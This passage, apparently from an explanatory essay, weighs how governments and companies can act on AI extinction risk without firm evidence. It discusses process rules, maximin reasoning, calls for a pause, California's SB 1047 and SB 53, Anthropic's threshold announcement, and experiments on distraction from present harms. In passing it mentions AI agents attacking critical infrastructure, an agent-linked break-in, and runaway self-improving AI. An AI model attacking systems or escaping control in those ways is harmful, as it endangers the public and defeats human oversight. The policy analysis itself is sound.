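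Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. His objection to the principle as stated is fair, since reasonable people reject many taxes and safety rules. It doesn't apply to a weaker version, that officials should publish their reasons so that people can examine them. Those reasons needn't include a probability of extinction. For instance, officials could cite the records of the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stricter rules on testing, and anyone could understand that reason.

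Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do more good than harm even if the extinction risk were negligible, so adopting them doesn't require certainty about that risk. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they gave examples in a September 2026 essay, arguing that alignment can't make AI safe by itself and that people should also monitor and contain AI systems, use AI to defend against attacks, and prepare to repair critical infrastructure afterwards. A water company that can restart its pumps after a cyberattack benefits whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI agent.

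Another reader of their earlier essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A government that took only measures with no net cost would do no more about a 30% risk than about a 0.001% risk. If the risk were really 30%, it would pass up many measures well worth their cost.

### Missing evidence as a reason for rules

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the best-developed reply to the call for strong evidence. It agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for strong evidence will systematically neglect some dangers. Companies disclose selectively. Researchers study what is easy to measure, such as openly offensive remarks by a chatbot, more than subtle prejudice or effects on society. Dangers without precedent leave no data. Much of the research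 also depends on the industry that regulation would affect. In one study, most computer science academics had received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

Casper and colleagues compare demands for more proof about AI with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also object that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 statement had business ties that it didn't originally disclose. (The article in *Science* lists such ties.)

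The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that there is enough evidence on AI to act. Tobacco companies disputed a large body of studies of people who had fallen ill. No such studies exist for an AI catastrophe, and honest people can also ask for better evidence.

Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between two kinds of rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, and *process* rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing information.

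Information about a risk can be worth a lot even when the evidence is too weak to justify a measure against it. Suppose a trillion-dollar loss is 4% likely, and $5 billion of better testing would cut that likelihood by a tenth. The testing would avoid $4 billion of expected loss, so it isn't quite worth its cost. Now suppose a study could reveal for certain, and in time, whether the loss is coming. If it is, which has a 4% chance, the government would spend the $5 billion and avoid $100 billion of expected loss, for a net gain of $95 billion. If it isn't, the government would spend nothing on testing. The study is therefore worth up to 4% of $95 billion, or $3.8 billion. A real study would be worth less because it would be imperfect.

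Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for process rules, including registering powerful models, commissioning outside risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of these aims as of February 2025, and the United States fully met one. Several of the rules require developers to write things down. Companies otherwise have a reason not to, because they can later lose a lawsuit over a memo about a danger. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice warning businesses about this risk.

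They acknowledge two objections, that paperwork is a burden and that it could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that any stricter rules would come from people persuaded by the new information. Another weakness is that process rules produce evidence but don't directly prevent harm. A developer could describe a dangerous model accurately, file the description on time and release the model anyway. If a catastrophe came soon, the evidence might arrive too late to use.

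### Choosing the best worst case

Tokson offers a *maximin* strategy for deciding without a reliable probability, in which policymakers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson considers this appropriate when a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the risk precisely. Tokson cites climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as areas where governments have acted on risks they could only estimate.

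Consider a measure that costs $5 billion and would definitely prevent a trillion-dollar catastrophe, if one were coming:

| Option | If no catastrophe was coming | If a catastrophe was coming | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No loss | $1,000 billion lost | $1,000 billion lost |
| Take the measure | $5 billion lost | $5 billion lost | $5 billion lost |

Maximin favours the measure without requiring a probability estimate, but only because the measure would definitely prevent the catastrophe. Most AI policies would only make a catastrophe less likely. If the measure removes 10% of the risk, the worst case is that the catastrophe happens anyway and the $5 billion is also lost, for a total loss of $1,005 billion. Strict maximin would then favour doing nothing, even if the catastrophe were 90% likely.

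Strict maximin can also lead to the opposite mistake. It would favour the measure in the table even if the measure cost $999 billion and the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. Tokson avoids this by requiring the risk to be nontrivial, and accepts that a rule might be unjustified if its likely benefits didn't outweigh the innovation it would prevent. These limits are sensible, but applying them requires some estimate of the probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

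The choice also depends on which worst cases people think of. Someone who fears a runaway AI will see a pause as the cautious option, but someone who fears that a hostile government would ignore the pause and build the most powerful AI first may see it as the riskier one.

Maximin is most useful for comparing measures that limit damage, such as backup controls for a power grid, because these improve the worst case. It is much less useful for measures that only change how likely the worst case is.

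### Acting before the science is settled

Cotra is far more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor but has some sympathy for their position. Cotra compares science to a court. A judge may exclude hearsay that would have helped the jury, because a system that admitted everything would convict more innocent people. Scientists also insist on strict standards, such as repeated experiments and review by other researchers, even though some individuals reach the truth much sooner.

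Cotra fears that if governments relied less on science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines and adopt other destructive policies than to write thoughtful rules for AI. This is a good argument against lowering the standard of evidence just for causes that seem important, since every cause seems important to its supporters. But Cotra also sees a serious chance that cautious norms about evidence will prove too slow for AI and get people killed.

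Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, calls for a pause in AI development now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a *TIME* essay, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and expects human choices over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome.

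Irving's 50% reflects several unresolved basic disputes about AI, which Irving expects to stay open "until it's too late to change course". Irving doesn't claim that the figure is precise. The IPCC tells its authors not to use a middling probability to reflect unresolved disputes.

The argument for a pause doesn't depend much on Irving's figure. Because the possible loss is extinction, a pause that worked would still pass the threshold if Irving had said 5%, or even 0.5%. The argument depends far more on whether a pause would work, which Irving's estimate of the danger doesn't settle. A pause might remove a great deal of the risk if every country with large data centres joined and researchers used the time well, but little if the leading companies stopped and others carried on.

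Extreme uncertainty is also a problem for people who oppose a pause. If the basic disputes can't be settled in time, waiting for evidence before pausing amounts to a decision to proceed, and people who favor waiting need a reason to think that proceeding is safe enough.

### Three decisions made without proof

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the bill was a process law that included one substantive rule, the ban on releasing such models.

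Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress opposed the bill, writing to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause such harm. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed at the time that many people calling for evidence-based policy criticized the bill and doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. Tokson supported the bill as a small step in the right direction.

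Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. He also objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. Casper and colleagues agree that cost is a poor measure of danger, but think this matters much less for process rules, where a mistake usually means that a company does unnecessary paperwork.

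A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and includes the duty to report critical safety incidents. It doesn't contain the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

No AI system had caused mass casualties in the intervening year, so the main objection to SB 1047 applied to SB 53 as well. The new law required less of developers, and apparently less evidence was needed to pass it. The threshold rule would predict this, though that doesn't prove Newsom reasoned this way. The political situation may have changed too, and companies had less reason to fight a weaker bill.

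Anthropic's decision in November 2026 was more openly based on a prediction. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed. In an earlier version of its prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares to the public, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

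The day before, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, makes a similar distinction. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he considers the risk from present models low but worries about the superintelligence that could follow if AI systems keep improving themselves.

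A safety threshold that counts only observed changes can be triggered too late if progress is fast. Suppose a company needs nine months to improve its security, and its models' capabilities double every six months. If it starts only after observing a dangerous level of capability, its models will be nearly three times as capable by the time the protection is ready. Relying on expected changes leads to more false alarms, however, and outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations.

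Narayanan and Kapoor's objection hardly applies to Anthropic's announcement. They accept that forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision-makers, and question only the use of these forecasts in public policy. A company that restricts itself doesn't need the consent of people who disagree with its forecast, whereas a government that imposed the same restriction on every developer would owe those people an explanation.

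| Decision | What it did | How it treated evidence of future harm |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Rejected duties that included a limit on releases | Demanded empirical support |
| Signing of SB 53, 2025 | Required disclosure and reporting | Accepted a possible harm as a reason to collect information |
| Anthropic's announcement, 2026 | Declared a company threshold met | Relied on expected progress |

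### Whether future harms crowd out present ones

Acting on projected harms might lead people to neglect harms already happening, a risk that none of these calculations include. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks, and about the connections between them.

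The complaint is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test part of it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

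Participants were randomly assigned to groups. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened.

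If existential warnings distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the change in average ratings after reading about existential risk:

| What participants rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
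| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The warnings made people more worried about existential harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the idea of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed significance, with a *p*-value of 0.051. It also didn't reappear in the third experiment, but that experiment included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect among them.

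People in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

The headline experiments are much weaker evidence about governments and funders. Participants read the headlines once and could rate every danger highly, because a high rating for one didn't limit the others. A regulator with 50 inspectors can't assign all of them to both deepfakes and runaway AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

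*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step behind those wider effects. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment, and the investment made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, that wouldn't mean anyone spent less on present harms.

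Budgets would be a better test than opinions of whether work on extreme risks crowds out work on present harms. If an agency received money for extreme risks and its spending on fraud or discrimination then fell relative to similar agencies that received none, that would be evidence of crowding out. Spending on present harms might even rise if concern about extreme risks enlarged the total budget.

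How much efforts against present and future harms compete for money also depends on the measure. Research on the goals of a superintelligence does little for someone whose voice a scammer has cloned, and money spent on it can't be spent on helping that victim. Incident reporting and stronger computer security help with both kinds of harm. Investigating the Hugging Face break-in, for example, is useful for both because the break-in harmed a company and was also a warning about more capable agents.
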